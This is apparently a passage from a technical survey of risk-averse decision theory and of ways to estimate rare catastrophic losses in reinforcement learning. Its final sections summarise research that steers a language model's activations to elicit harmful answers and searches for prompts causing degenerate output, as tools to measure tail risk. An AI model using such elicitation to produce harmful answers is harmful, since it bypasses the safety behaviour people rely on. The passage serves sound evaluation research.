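Another way to criticize such preferences is to show that they cost the agent something for nothing. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, makes this case against Buchak's theory. (The sure-thing principle is a close relative of independence.) The argument has two premises:

1. Preferences that violate the principle can lead an agent to adopt a strategy that is worse, however things turn out, than another one available to it.
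2. Adopting such a strategy is irrational.

In the two-accident example, a sophisticated static CVaR agent would give up as much as 0.016 at the start to remove its option of buying protection later. If it gives up 0.01 to do so, it loses 0.01 when all goes well and 200.01 when both accidents happen. It would have lost 0 and 200, respectively, by keeping the option and never using it.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts the second premise but disputes the first. A resolute agent sticks to its plan, so it keeps the option and leaves it unused. Buchak argues that this strategy isn't available to a sophisticated agent, because there is no time at which the agent can choose it. Briggs replies that the agent can perform every step of the strategy, and that this is enough to make it available.

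Buchak compares the agent at two different times to two people whose separate choices leave both worse off than cooperation would. On the standard view neither person is irrational, since each did the best they could given what the other would do. Buchak concedes that supporters of the theory who use this defence can't combine sophisticated choice with the view that norms of rationality apply to an agent over time.

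In an MDP, the budget method described earlier makes a static CVaR agent resolute. The agent then avoids the wasteful payment, but only by giving up its extra caution after the first accident, when the catastrophe has become a thousand times more likely.

Nested CVaR has a different weakness. An agent using it never accepts a sure loss to remove an option, but gives the two-accident loss 20 times the weight of a single event with the same probability. With L = 200, the agent would accept a sure loss of up to 0.076 to have one random draw instead of two decide both accidents, even though the probability of losing 200 stays the same.

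Buchak discusses a related example by the philosopher James Joyce, in which an agent with r(x) = x² can buy a bet from one bookmaker for 10 cents and sell the same bet to another for 50 cents. The bet pays $1 with probability 0.3. Considering each offer alone, the agent values the bet at 9 cents as a buyer and wants at least 51 cents to sell it. It therefore refuses both offers and passes up a guaranteed 40 cents.

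Buchak replies that only a myopic agent would do this. An agent that knows about both offers compares whole plans, sees that buying and selling guarantees a profit, and accepts both. If it doesn't know that the second offer is coming, refusing the first isn't a mistake by its own standards. The reply works for an agent that applies its weights to the whole trajectory, but not for one that evaluates each bet separately.

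### The long run

Over many independent repetitions, the average loss per step gets close to the expected loss. If an agent faces the same choice many times, its losses add up, and it cares about the total, then choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time will almost certainly leave it better off.

When a loss is rare, "many" has to mean far more than 1/p. Suppose that in the test case the agent can suffer the loss more than once, and that L is 500,000, so a risk-neutral agent runs policy B.

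| Steps | Total cost of policy A | Expected cost of policy B | Chance that B costs more than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 8% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 5 million | 0.16% |
| 100 million | 100 million | 50 million | below 1 in 10¹⁶ |

Policy B also looks safe over 1,000 steps, but only because the loss will probably not happen in that time. If it does, policy B loses at least 500 times as much as policy A. The agent can begin to rely on losses averaging out only after tens of millions of steps.

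With enough repetitions, the argument against entropic risk is very strong. When λ = 1, the critical loss is 14.4 for any number of steps. An L of 15 exceeds this, so the agent gives up 100 million over 100 million steps to avoid losses expected to total about 1,500. Policy B would lose more only if the catastrophe happened more than 6 million times, and the expected number is 100.

Repetition affects Buchak's theory differently. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational agents evaluate courses of action extended over time, the theory makes approximately the same recommendations as expected utility. Thoma treats this as a challenge to the theory, which was meant to replace expected utility. In the test case, with r(x) = x², the critical loss for a single step is 500,000. It rises to about 656,000 if the agent evaluates a million steps together, and to about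 947,000 for 100 million steps, which is close to the risk-neutral figure.

None of this helps when a loss ends the sequence, because there are no later steps to bring the average back towards its expected value. If a million robots each run policy B for a million steps, about 630,000 of them are destroyed. No individual robot gets the average outcome. The fleet's owner can rely on the average number of losses, but only if the failures are independent, because a large fleet doesn't help against a software fault that destroys every robot at once.

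An agent can still use expected value for a terminal loss, as in the earlier calculation that set L to the value of the future, but it needs a justification that doesn't rely on long-run averages.

### Buchak's defence of global risk attitudes

Buchak holds that decision theory aims to identify rationally permissible ways of taking the means to one's ends. Utilities measure how much an agent values each outcome, and probabilities measure how likely the agent thinks each one is. Buchak argues that two agents with the same utilities and probabilities can still reasonably disagree about whether a better worst case makes up for a less impressive best case. The risk function r represents an agent's attitude toward this trade-off.

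If Buchak is right, the argument for independence has a gap. The outcomes X and Z never occur together, but adding Z to a gamble can change its minimum and its spread. An agent that cares about these global properties has a reason to compare X and Y differently once Z is added.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent's valuations should be accurate estimates. Suppose a fair coin decides two bets, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. Expected value puts each bet at 50, while an agent with r(x) = x² puts each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors total 5,000 for the expected-value estimates and 6,250 for the agent's. Buchak replies that the value of a gamble isn't an estimate of what it will pay, and that adding up squared errors assumes mistakes about good and bad outcomes matter equally, which is the point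 in dispute.

Thoma and Weisberg object that the theory's results depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. With r(x) = x², a gamble that gives a utility of 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability is worth 5/9. If one first combines the two worst outcomes into one, with their risk-weighted value of 1/4 as its utility, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Expected utility gives the same answer either way. Buchak accepts that the theory applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about.

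Described in that much detail, a guaranteed million dollars might not make life better, because illness or a lawsuit could cancel out its benefits. Thoma and Weisberg model this by replacing each prize in the Allais paradox with a normal distribution around its original utility. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the guaranteed million is worth 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the theory no longer recommends taking the million, the choice that motivated it. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 restores the Allais pattern for powers of r from about 2.05 to just under 2.9, but the agent must then be extraordinarily sure that a million dollars will improve its life.

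Buchak offers two replies. First, the distributions should be skewed, because wealth mainly makes the worst outcomes less likely. With skewed distributions and a smaller utility difference between $1 million and $5 million, r(x) = x² restores the pattern for standard deviations up to 0.17. Second, people in a thought experiment treat the million as a stand-in for something valuable in itself. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raise technical and philosophical problems for both replies in *No escape from Allais*.

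The objection is weaker against giving catastrophes extra weight. Suppose other uncertainties add the same independent noise, with a standard deviation of 100, to the losses from policies A and B. With r(x) = x², the critical loss stays at about 500,000, because the catastrophe is still far worse than anything the noise can produce. The critical loss approaches the risk-neutral 1,000,000 only if the noise is much larger than the catastrophe.

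Briggs also argues that the theory makes decisions harder to simplify, since the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the rest. Buchak agrees in part, but shows that an agent can simplify a decision by grouping outcomes that are next to each other in the ranking. Catastrophes all lie at the bottom of the ranking, so an agent can consider them separately from ordinary outcomes.

Buchak's defence doesn't determine how cautious a designer should be, though. It permits both r(x) = x², which at most doubles the weight of a rare loss, and r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), under which rare losses dominate. A risk-neutral agent is also rational on this view.

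### Guarding against a wrong model

The argument from model error doesn't depend on any special attitude to risk. The agent's probabilities come from a model, the model may be wrong, and a cautious agent should prefer a policy that does well under every model close to its own. CVaR and entropic risk both have this form. For a loss X and a model P,

CVaR(X) = max over Q of E_Q[X], subject to Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω

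ρ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − (1/λ) × D(Q, P) }

Here Q is an alternative model, E_Q is the expected value under it, and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far Q is from P:

D(Q, P) = Σ Q(ω) × ln(Q(ω)/P(ω))

Godbout and Durand give the first formula in terms of rewards. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a general version of the second formula that allows other measures of distance. Both formulas fit the earlier description of a game against an opponent who changes the probabilities. Entropic risk penalizes the opponent for moving away from the original probabilities instead of setting a fixed limit as CVaR does, so the opponent has to trade off pessimism against plausibility. Moehle describes this trade-off in a related control problem.

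In the test case, the CVaR opponent raises the probability of catastrophe to 0.00002, as before. Under entropic risk, the opponent raises it to

q = p × exp(λL) / (1 − p + p × exp(λL))

With p = 0.000001, α = 0.05 and λ = 1, the shifted probabilities are:

| Loss L | Shifted probability, CVaR | Shifted probability, entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0000027 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.022 |
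| 14.4 (entropic critical loss) | 0.00002 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.998 |

At the entropic critical loss, the shifted model has an expected loss of 9.08. Subtracting the distance penalty of 8.08 leaves 1, which is the loss under policy A.

This is a fairly convincing defence of CVaR, because an estimate of one in a million could easily be wrong by a factor of 20. It works less well for entropic risk, where the assumed error depends on the size of the loss. If the loss L rises from 10 to 20, the agent acts as though a one-in-a-million event had gone from unlikely to almost certain, although it has learned nothing new about the event's probability.

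A supporter of expected value can also account for model error by averaging over models. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that p is one in a million and 10% confident that it is one in 10,000. The average probability is about 0.000011, and the risk-neutral critical loss falls from 1,000,000 to about 92,000. The agent becomes more cautious without changing its valuation, but it must be able to assign probabilities to the models. When it can't, the worst-case approach is more attractive.

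### Unbounded stakes

Expected value has a problem of its own when losses can be arbitrarily large. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a small payment of 1 and threatens an enormous loss if the agent refuses. The agent puts the probability that the threat will be carried out at one in a trillion. A risk-neutral agent still pays if the threatened loss exceeds a trillion, and the stranger can threaten a loss of any size.

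A natural reply is that larger threats are less believable. Suppose the probability falls as L^(−k), where L is the threatened loss. With losses at face value, an agent refuses to pay for large enough threats under these conditions:

| Valuation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, or CVaR | k above 1 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, δ = 0.69 | k above about 1.45 |
| Weight √p | k above 2 |
| Prelec, or entropic risk | never |

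Valuations that let rare losses dominate make the agent easier to exploit. For example, an entropic agent with λ = 1 accepts a certain loss of 1 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 29.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty isn't specific to expected value. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹.

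Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three unattractive properties: it is reckless, it is timid, or it violates transitivity. A theory is reckless if it implies that any sure thing is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. It is timid if it implies that a slightly lower probability of a prize is sometimes not worth accepting, however much larger the prize becomes. If it violates transitivity, each trade in a series can be an improvement even though the whole series is not.

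The same argument applies to losses. A theory is negatively reckless if it ranks any sure loss above an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger one. In the test case, this means that a critical loss exists for every c and every positive p. Expected value, CVaR, entropic risk and minimax all meet this condition when losses are unbounded, and so does Buchak's theory if utility is unbounded. VaR doesn't, because it ignores any loss with probability below α. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) calls a similar principle Fanaticism and states it for both extreme goods and extreme disasters.

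The usual way to avoid recklessness is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this has strange consequences. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory, meaning one with such a limit, might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving lives is never better, however many lives would be saved. Suppose the project is then changed so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it used to save 1,000, and 999 lives in the other 1%. That seems much better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, the project has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the timid theory is wrong.

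A limit on value can also make distant events relevant to local decisions. If the world is already close to the upper limit because of good things that happened long ago in remote galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth adds almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit, since additional years of bad life don't seem to be less bad than earlier ones.

A discounted MDP with bounded rewards limits the total discounted loss, whether or not its designer wants it to. If the agent can lose at most 1,000 per step and γ = 0.99, its total discounted loss can't exceed 100,000, so a risk-neutral agent will never give up 1 unit of reward to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. The limit also rules out Pascal's mugging.

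Taleb and colleagues go to the other extreme and treat ruin as an infinite loss. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. If every policy carries some risk of an infinite loss, expected value can't rank the policies, just as entropic risk can't rank them in neurotic breakdown.

### Chichilnisky's axioms

In 2000, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a different set of axioms for choices that involve catastrophes. Under these axioms, the valuation must be continuous and linear in the utilities of the outcomes, and neither rare nor frequent events alone may determine the ranking.

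Rare events have no influence, in Chichilnisky's sense, if whenever the agent strictly prefers one gamble to another, there is some probability ε such that changing the outcomes of events less likely than ε never reverses the preference. Under expected utility, rare events have no influence in this sense whenever utility is bounded. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, changing what happens in an event of probability ε alters each gamble's expected utility by at most ε. So if the expected utilities of two gambles differ by more than 2ε, no such change can reverse their ranking.

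Frequent events have no influence if changing the outcomes everywhere except in an event of tiny probability never reverses the ranking. A valuation that considers only what happens in ever rarer events fails that test. The valuations that pass both have the form

ν × (expected utility) + (1 − ν) × (a term that depends only on arbitrarily rare events)

with ν strictly between 0 and 1. They keep a version of independence but give up a form of continuity.

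The second term requires an infinite sequence of ever rarer events, so it has no exact counterpart in the test case or in any MDP with finitely many trajectories. A designer could imitate it by giving a named catastrophe a fixed extra weight. With ν = 0.99, the catastrophe's decision weight in the test case is 0.99p + 0.01. The critical loss is then about 100 whether the probability is one in a million or one in a trillion, so rare losses dominate.

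The axioms require ν to be below 1 but don't determine its value, and the results depend heavily on it. With ν = 0.9999, the critical loss is about 9,900 instead of 100. The criticism of expected utility is also weaker than it sounds, because ε can depend on the pair of gambles. With a bounded utility function, a one-in-a-million loss can still determine the choice when the alternatives are otherwise close.

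### Risk aversion and human extinction

Pettigrew uses risk-weighted theories to raise a problem for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that affect the long-run future. Many longtermists want to prevent human extinction because the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives. But it could also contain an enormous number of miserable lives, which would be the worst outcome. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may therefore consider a long future worse than none. If it does, then on longtermists' own view of what is valuable, it should try to hasten extinction.

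A simple example shows how much depends on the valuation. Suppose a long future has a value of either 1 or −1, while early extinction has a value of 0. The agent prefers extinction if the chance of a miserable future is above the following level:

| Valuation | Chance of misery above which the agent prefers extinction |
|---|---|
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 57% |
| Risk-neutral | 50% |
| Buchak, r(x) = x² | 29% |
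| Weight √p | 25% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Minimax | 0% |

The agent with Prelec's weights overweights rare losses more than most, but it is the most tolerant because the function underweights probabilities above 37%. The agent that uses CVaR would choose extinction to avoid a 3% chance of misery.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to take the conclusion as a reason to reject longtermists' values or their consequentialist ethics, but he remains agnostic about what to conclude. One could also take it as a reason to reject strong risk aversion in moral decisions.

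*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, makes three objections. The first is that the case for so much risk aversion is weak. The second is that appealing to future people's attitudes to risk doesn't help, because present actions affect who will exist and what their attitudes will be. The third is that even a very risk-averse agent might do better to reduce the risks humanity will face than to hasten extinction. In the example above, an agent with r(x) = x² prefers extinction when the chance of misery is 35%, but prefers the long future if it can lower that chance to 25%.

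Buchak holds that people should by default be risk-avoidant when choosing for others. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* questions whether this default extends to decisions that affect who will exist. It argues that no known principle for combining people's interests both works when the population can vary and respects their risk attitudes when the population is fixed.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

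The simplest protection against Pascal's mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and Beckstead and Thomas name Smith (2014) and Monton (2019) as recent supporters. *Summary*, a post about a working paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, also describes it as a protection.

With a threshold of 0.00001, the agent ignores the one-in-a-million loss in the test case, however large it is. But if policy B runs for 1,000 steps, as in the earlier example, and ends if the loss occurs, the risk over the whole trajectory is about 0.001, or 100 times the threshold. An agent that applies the threshold to each step still won't give up any reward to avoid the loss. An agent that applies it to the whole trajectory will give up a total reward of 1 to avoid any loss above about 1,000.

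Dividing outcomes more finely has a similar effect. If a catastrophe with a probability of 0.001 can happen in 1,000 equally likely ways that differ by a penny, each way has a probability of one in a million and the agent ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule ignores every outcome of a continuous distribution, because each exact outcome has a probability of zero.

The proposed repair, tail discounting, first ranks the outcomes, as Quiggin's theory does. The agent sets aside the worst and best outcomes, up to a total probability of ε at each end. It compares policies by their expected value over the remaining outcomes and uses the tails only to break ties. Splitting the catastrophe into 1,000 versions now makes no difference, because the versions are next to each other in the ranking. With ε = 0.00001, the critical loss for the 1,000-step trajectory is about 1,010.

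Tail discounting still depends on how one divides time. An agent that applies it at every step always ignores the loss, while one that applies it to the whole trajectory doesn't. Beckstead and Thomas also consider tail discounting an especially extreme form of timidity.

Evaluating whole trajectories solves the problem for one agent but not for a group. If a million agents each run policy B once, each ignores the risk because it is below the threshold, yet the chance that at least one of them suffers the loss is 63%. Accounting for this requires evaluating all their decisions together, and the threshold does not determine which decisions belong in the group.

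## Estimating losses that have hardly ever been observed

A learning agent can ignore small probabilities even if it has no threshold below which it discards them, because it can weight only the losses in its data. As in the earlier waiting-time calculation, the probability that n independent trajectories all miss an event of probability p is (1 − p)^n. An agent therefore needs about 3 million trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million loss in the test case, and with 10,000 it has a 1% chance.

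By the same arithmetic, if the loss has not occurred in n trajectories, one can rule out only probabilities above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand trajectories without the loss are therefore consistent with a probability as high as 0.0003, which is 300 times the true figure.

### Before and after the first sighting

Until the loss occurs, its observed frequency is zero, so none of the valuations gives it any weight. If the loss then turns up once in 10,000 trajectories, the estimated probability jumps to 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. With c = 1, the critical loss changes as follows:

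| Valuation | True probability known | No sighting in 10,000 | One sighting in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1,000,000 | none | 10,000 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 50,000 | none | 500 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, δ = 0.69 | 13,800 | none | 577 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 247 | none | 69 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 1 | 14.4 | none | 9.8 |
| Minimax | 1 | none | 1 |

Observing the loss once makes the risk-neutral and CVaR agents a hundred times too cautious. The entropic agent's critical loss is only a third too low, because it depends weakly on the loss probability p. When rare losses dominate an agent's valuation, whether the loss has appeared at all matters much more than how often it has appeared.

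These errors don't always cancel out across many agents. If each agent has 10,000 trajectories, about 1% of the agents see the loss and overestimate its probability a hundredfold, while the rest put it at zero. The average estimate of p is correct, and so is the average CVaR weight. But the average weight under Prelec's function is 0.00014, compared with a true weight of 0.0040. With small samples, a steep weighting function gives rare losses less weight on average than it would if p were known.

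When no catastrophe has been observed, a prior can keep the estimate of its probability per trajectory, p, above zero. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates p after n trajectories as (catastrophes observed + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 trajectories without a catastrophe. The prior then determines how cautious the agent is until n gets close to 1/p.

### Weighted sums of sorted losses

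Estimates of CVaR and of prospect-theory value both apply the earlier rank-based weights to the sampled losses. If L₁ is the worst of n losses, L₂ the next worst and so on, the estimate is

Σ [w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n)] × Lᵢ

with the sum running from i = 1 to n. (Prospect theory first applies its value function to each loss.) For CVaR, this is the plain average of the αn worst losses. The table gives the weight of the single worst loss:

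| Valuation | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, δ = 0.69 | 0.0084 | 0.0017 |
| Weight √p | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 0.030 | 0.014 |

Ten times as much data reduces the influence of the worst loss tenfold under CVaR, but only by half under Prelec's function. One unlucky trajectory can therefore distort the Prelec-weighted estimate even in a large sample.

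Prashanth and colleagues work out how this slows convergence. With n samples, the observed cumulative probabilities are typically within about 1/√n of the true ones. If w has a limited slope, the weights are off by a similar amount, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. If w is steeper, a small error in probability becomes a larger error in weight. Suppose w satisfies

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ H × |x − y|^h

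for some constant H and some exponent h below 1. The number of samples needed for an error of ε then grows as (1/ε)^(2/h). For the √p rule, h is 0.5, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. For the Tversky-Kahneman function it takes about 7.5 times as many.

The number of samples required also grows with the largest possible loss M. The printed bound contains M² whatever h is, but the argument gives M^(2/h). Under √p, where h = 1/2, a tenfold larger loss therefore requires 10,000 times as many samples for the same absolute accuracy. Prelec's function doesn't satisfy the condition for any h, because it falls more slowly than every positive power of p near zero, so the bound gives no convergence rate for it. The paper nevertheless cites it as an example of a weighting function.

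CVaR avoids the steep slope, but with α = 0.001 and 50,000 trajectories, only the 50 largest losses determine the estimate. If α is smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, the estimate can't be higher than the worst loss in the sample.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad outcomes

Extreme value theory uses moderately bad losses to estimate much worse ones. The usual method starts by choosing a high threshold u and recording by how much each larger loss exceeds it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once u is high enough:

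P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a fat tail that falls as a power of y, and if ξ is 1 or more the expected loss is infinite.

The fitted curve provides an estimate of CVaR beyond the data. Let s be the probability of exceeding u, divided by α. For ξ between 0 and 1,

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

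and for ξ = 0 it is u + σ × (1 + ln s). Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sampled losses exceed a threshold of 10, and that σ = 5. The estimates for three values of ξ are:

| Shape ξ | CVaR, worst 1 in 10,000 | CVaR, worst 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 257 |
| 0.4 | 248 | 1,576 |

The further the extrapolation goes, the more the estimate depends on ξ. It also depends on the threshold. Pérez Mendoza and Godin explain that a low threshold leaves more data to fit, but the Pareto formula may not describe the losses above it. If the threshold is high, too few observations remain. Their program tries 20 thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles, tests the fit at each, and uses the ordinary CVaR estimate if no fit is acceptable.

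They estimate ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses, which works only if ξ is below 0.5, and they restrict it to that range. The method will give misleading estimates for fatter tails. For example, the earlier loss that exceeds x with probability x^(−1.2) has ξ = 0.83, and its CVaR over the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes is about 12,900. With ξ capped at 0.5 and a threshold that 5% of losses exceed, the formula gives about 2,700, even if the mean excess is estimated exactly.

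Extrapolation fails if the worst losses have a different cause from the moderate ones. Suppose a policy's everyday losses are exponential with a mean of 1, and an unrelated fault causes a loss of 1,000,000 one time in a million. A sample without the fault fits an exponential tail well and gives a CVaR of 14.8 for the worst one-in-a-million outcomes, but the true figure is about 1,000,000. Policy B in the test case is an even clearer example because it has no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

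### A hedging experiment

Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the method on a problem where the data do contain some evidence of the extremes. A neural network trades a share to cover the payout on an option, which pays if the share price rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days. The simulated price jumps by about 50% once every ten years on average, so most paths end with no payout.

They trained one network on the ordinary estimate of CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes and an otherwise identical one on the extrapolated estimate. They then compared the hedging errors on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts. Positive errors are losses:

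| Hedging error | Ordinary CVaR estimate | Extrapolated CVaR estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extrapolating network did much better on the extreme paths and not visibly worse elsewhere. According to the paper, this is not evidence that risk falls by as much under the original market distribution, where such paths make up only 0.1% of cases.

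Another reason for caution is that, over four training runs, the two methods ended with similar CVaR on validation data, although both were trained to reduce it. The extreme paths are those with the largest payouts, but a given network may lose most on other paths, so the extrapolating network may have had more of its worst losses there. Increasing the training data from 50,000 to 400,000 paths also didn't clearly improve either method. If a shortage of extreme observations explained the difference between the methods, more data should have narrowed it by improving the ordinary method.

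### How much data the guarantees require

Theoretical bounds give the amount of data that an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy in the hardest MDPs of a given size. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study iterated CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of ε, the bounds are, apart from constants and logarithms,

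Sufficient: SA / [(1 − γ)⁴ × α² × ε²]

Necessary: (1 − γα) × SA / [(1 − γ)⁴ × α × ε²]

Reducing α from 0.05 to 0.005 makes the necessary number of samples about ten times larger, because the agent's objective depends only on the worst fraction α of next states and few samples fall in that fraction. The proof of the lower bound on this number uses MDPs in which the bad transition has a probability close to α, so the agent has to estimate that probability accurately to choose the right action.

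The probability of the catastrophe doesn't appear in either formula, because its effect is in ε. Rescaling a loss of 50,000 to the range from 0 to 1 turns a sure loss of 1 into 0.00002. An agent that must detect a difference of that size needs an equally small ε, which makes the factor 1/ε² 2.5 billion. With a larger ε, the agent can satisfy the guarantee and still choose the wrong policy in the test case.

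When α is no larger than p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP, CVaR at each step becomes the worst case. Deng and colleagues show that the number of samples needed is then about SA/p_min, regardless of the desired accuracy or the horizon. The agent only has to see each possible next state once, without estimating its probability, but it doesn't know whether it has seen them all. Du and colleagues leave open how such an agent should decide when to stop collecting data, because they could not establish confidence intervals for a minimum.

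Without a simulator, the agent also has to reach the dangerous states to learn about them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, errors about a state matter in proportion to how often the agent visits it. Du and colleagues show that this does not hold for iterated CVaR, where a hard-to-reach state can account for much of what the agent loses while learning.

For entropic risk, the cost grows exponentially. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. For small ε and episodes of H steps, both grow as

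exp(λG) × SAH / (λ²ε²)

where G is the largest total reward possible in one episode. The reason is closely related to the logarithmic critical loss. A loss of size G can affect an entropic agent's choice even if its probability is only about exp(−λG), and an event that rare takes about exp(λG) episodes to observe. In the test case, L plays the role of G. With λ = 1 and L at its critical value of 14.4, the exponential factor is just under 2 million. Raising L to 20 increases it to 485 million.

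Essakine and Vernade attribute the large number of samples needed to the mismatch between the true distribution and the shifted one that entropic risk implies. At the critical loss, the catastrophe has a shifted probability of 0.63, but only one trajectory in a million contains it. The variance of exp(λX) is about 400,000 times the square of its mean, so estimating policy B's entropic risk to within about 0.1 takes roughly 40 million trajectories.

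### Why CVaR training discards most of its data

The algorithms behind the upper bounds build a model of the environment. Many practical algorithms instead generate a batch of trajectories and adjust the policy directly, in the direction that would have improved the results. When the objective is CVaR, only the worst fraction α of the batch counts. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses batches of 20 trajectories with α at 0.1 or 0.2, so plain CVaR training would learn from two or four trajectories per batch.

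The update weights each bad trajectory by how far its return falls below the cut-off. If the worst returns are all equal, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. In the test case, the worst returns under policy B are all equal until the catastrophe first happens.

Luo and Delage's remedy uses the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. They train the agent on

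(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × (average VaR over levels from 0 to α)

with ω between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal for every policy, so ω changes how the agent learns without changing its goal. The benefit comes from the way it estimates the second term. The VaR of a whole trajectory has a Bellman equation if the agent keeps track of its quantile level along with the state. Every observed transition then helps the agent estimate the whole range of quantiles, so good trajectories contribute as well as bad ones.

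In a maze where the shortest route crosses a square with a very noisy reward, plain CVaR training failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new method quickly learned to take the longer, safe route. It also learned to avoid noisy regions in lunar-landing and pole-balancing tasks. Luo and Delage haven't proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but they can reduce ω to zero during training so that it ends with plain CVaR updates.

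The dangers in these tests are common. An agent encounters the noise every time it enters the square, so a few visits are enough to detect it. Using all 20 trajectories instead of two uses the data better, but it can't detect a loss that doesn't occur in any of them.

### Making rare losses common in a simulator

Importance sampling makes a rare loss more likely in a simulator than it is in reality, then reduces the weight of each occurrence to compensate. In the test case, one could simulate policy B with a catastrophe probability of 0.1 and give each catastrophe a weight of 0.00001. Estimating p to within 10% would then take about 900 runs, compared with 100 million ordinary runs.

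Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

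Another approach splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. In the earlier example of two accidents in a row, one can estimate the chance of the first accident, then estimate the chance of the second by starting new simulations from the state that follows the first. With 100,000 runs for each stage, the estimate of the combined one-in-a-million risk is accurate to about 14%. Direct simulation would need 50 million runs for the same accuracy.

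Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting to find prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They repeatedly keep the most severe cases and search nearby for worse ones, which requires a graded measure of severity so that there are intermediate cases to keep. They generate their prompts artificially and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

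### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test to predict whether a model will misbehave when it handles many more queries. A test in which nothing goes wrong gives no direct information about that risk, so the paper measures the probability q that each query will produce the behaviour, which can be positive even if the behaviour never appears. It converts q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect among a larger number of queries.

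When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest q among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tested for misuse, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They didn't test forecasts for query counts more than a thousand times the sample size. They also assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries.

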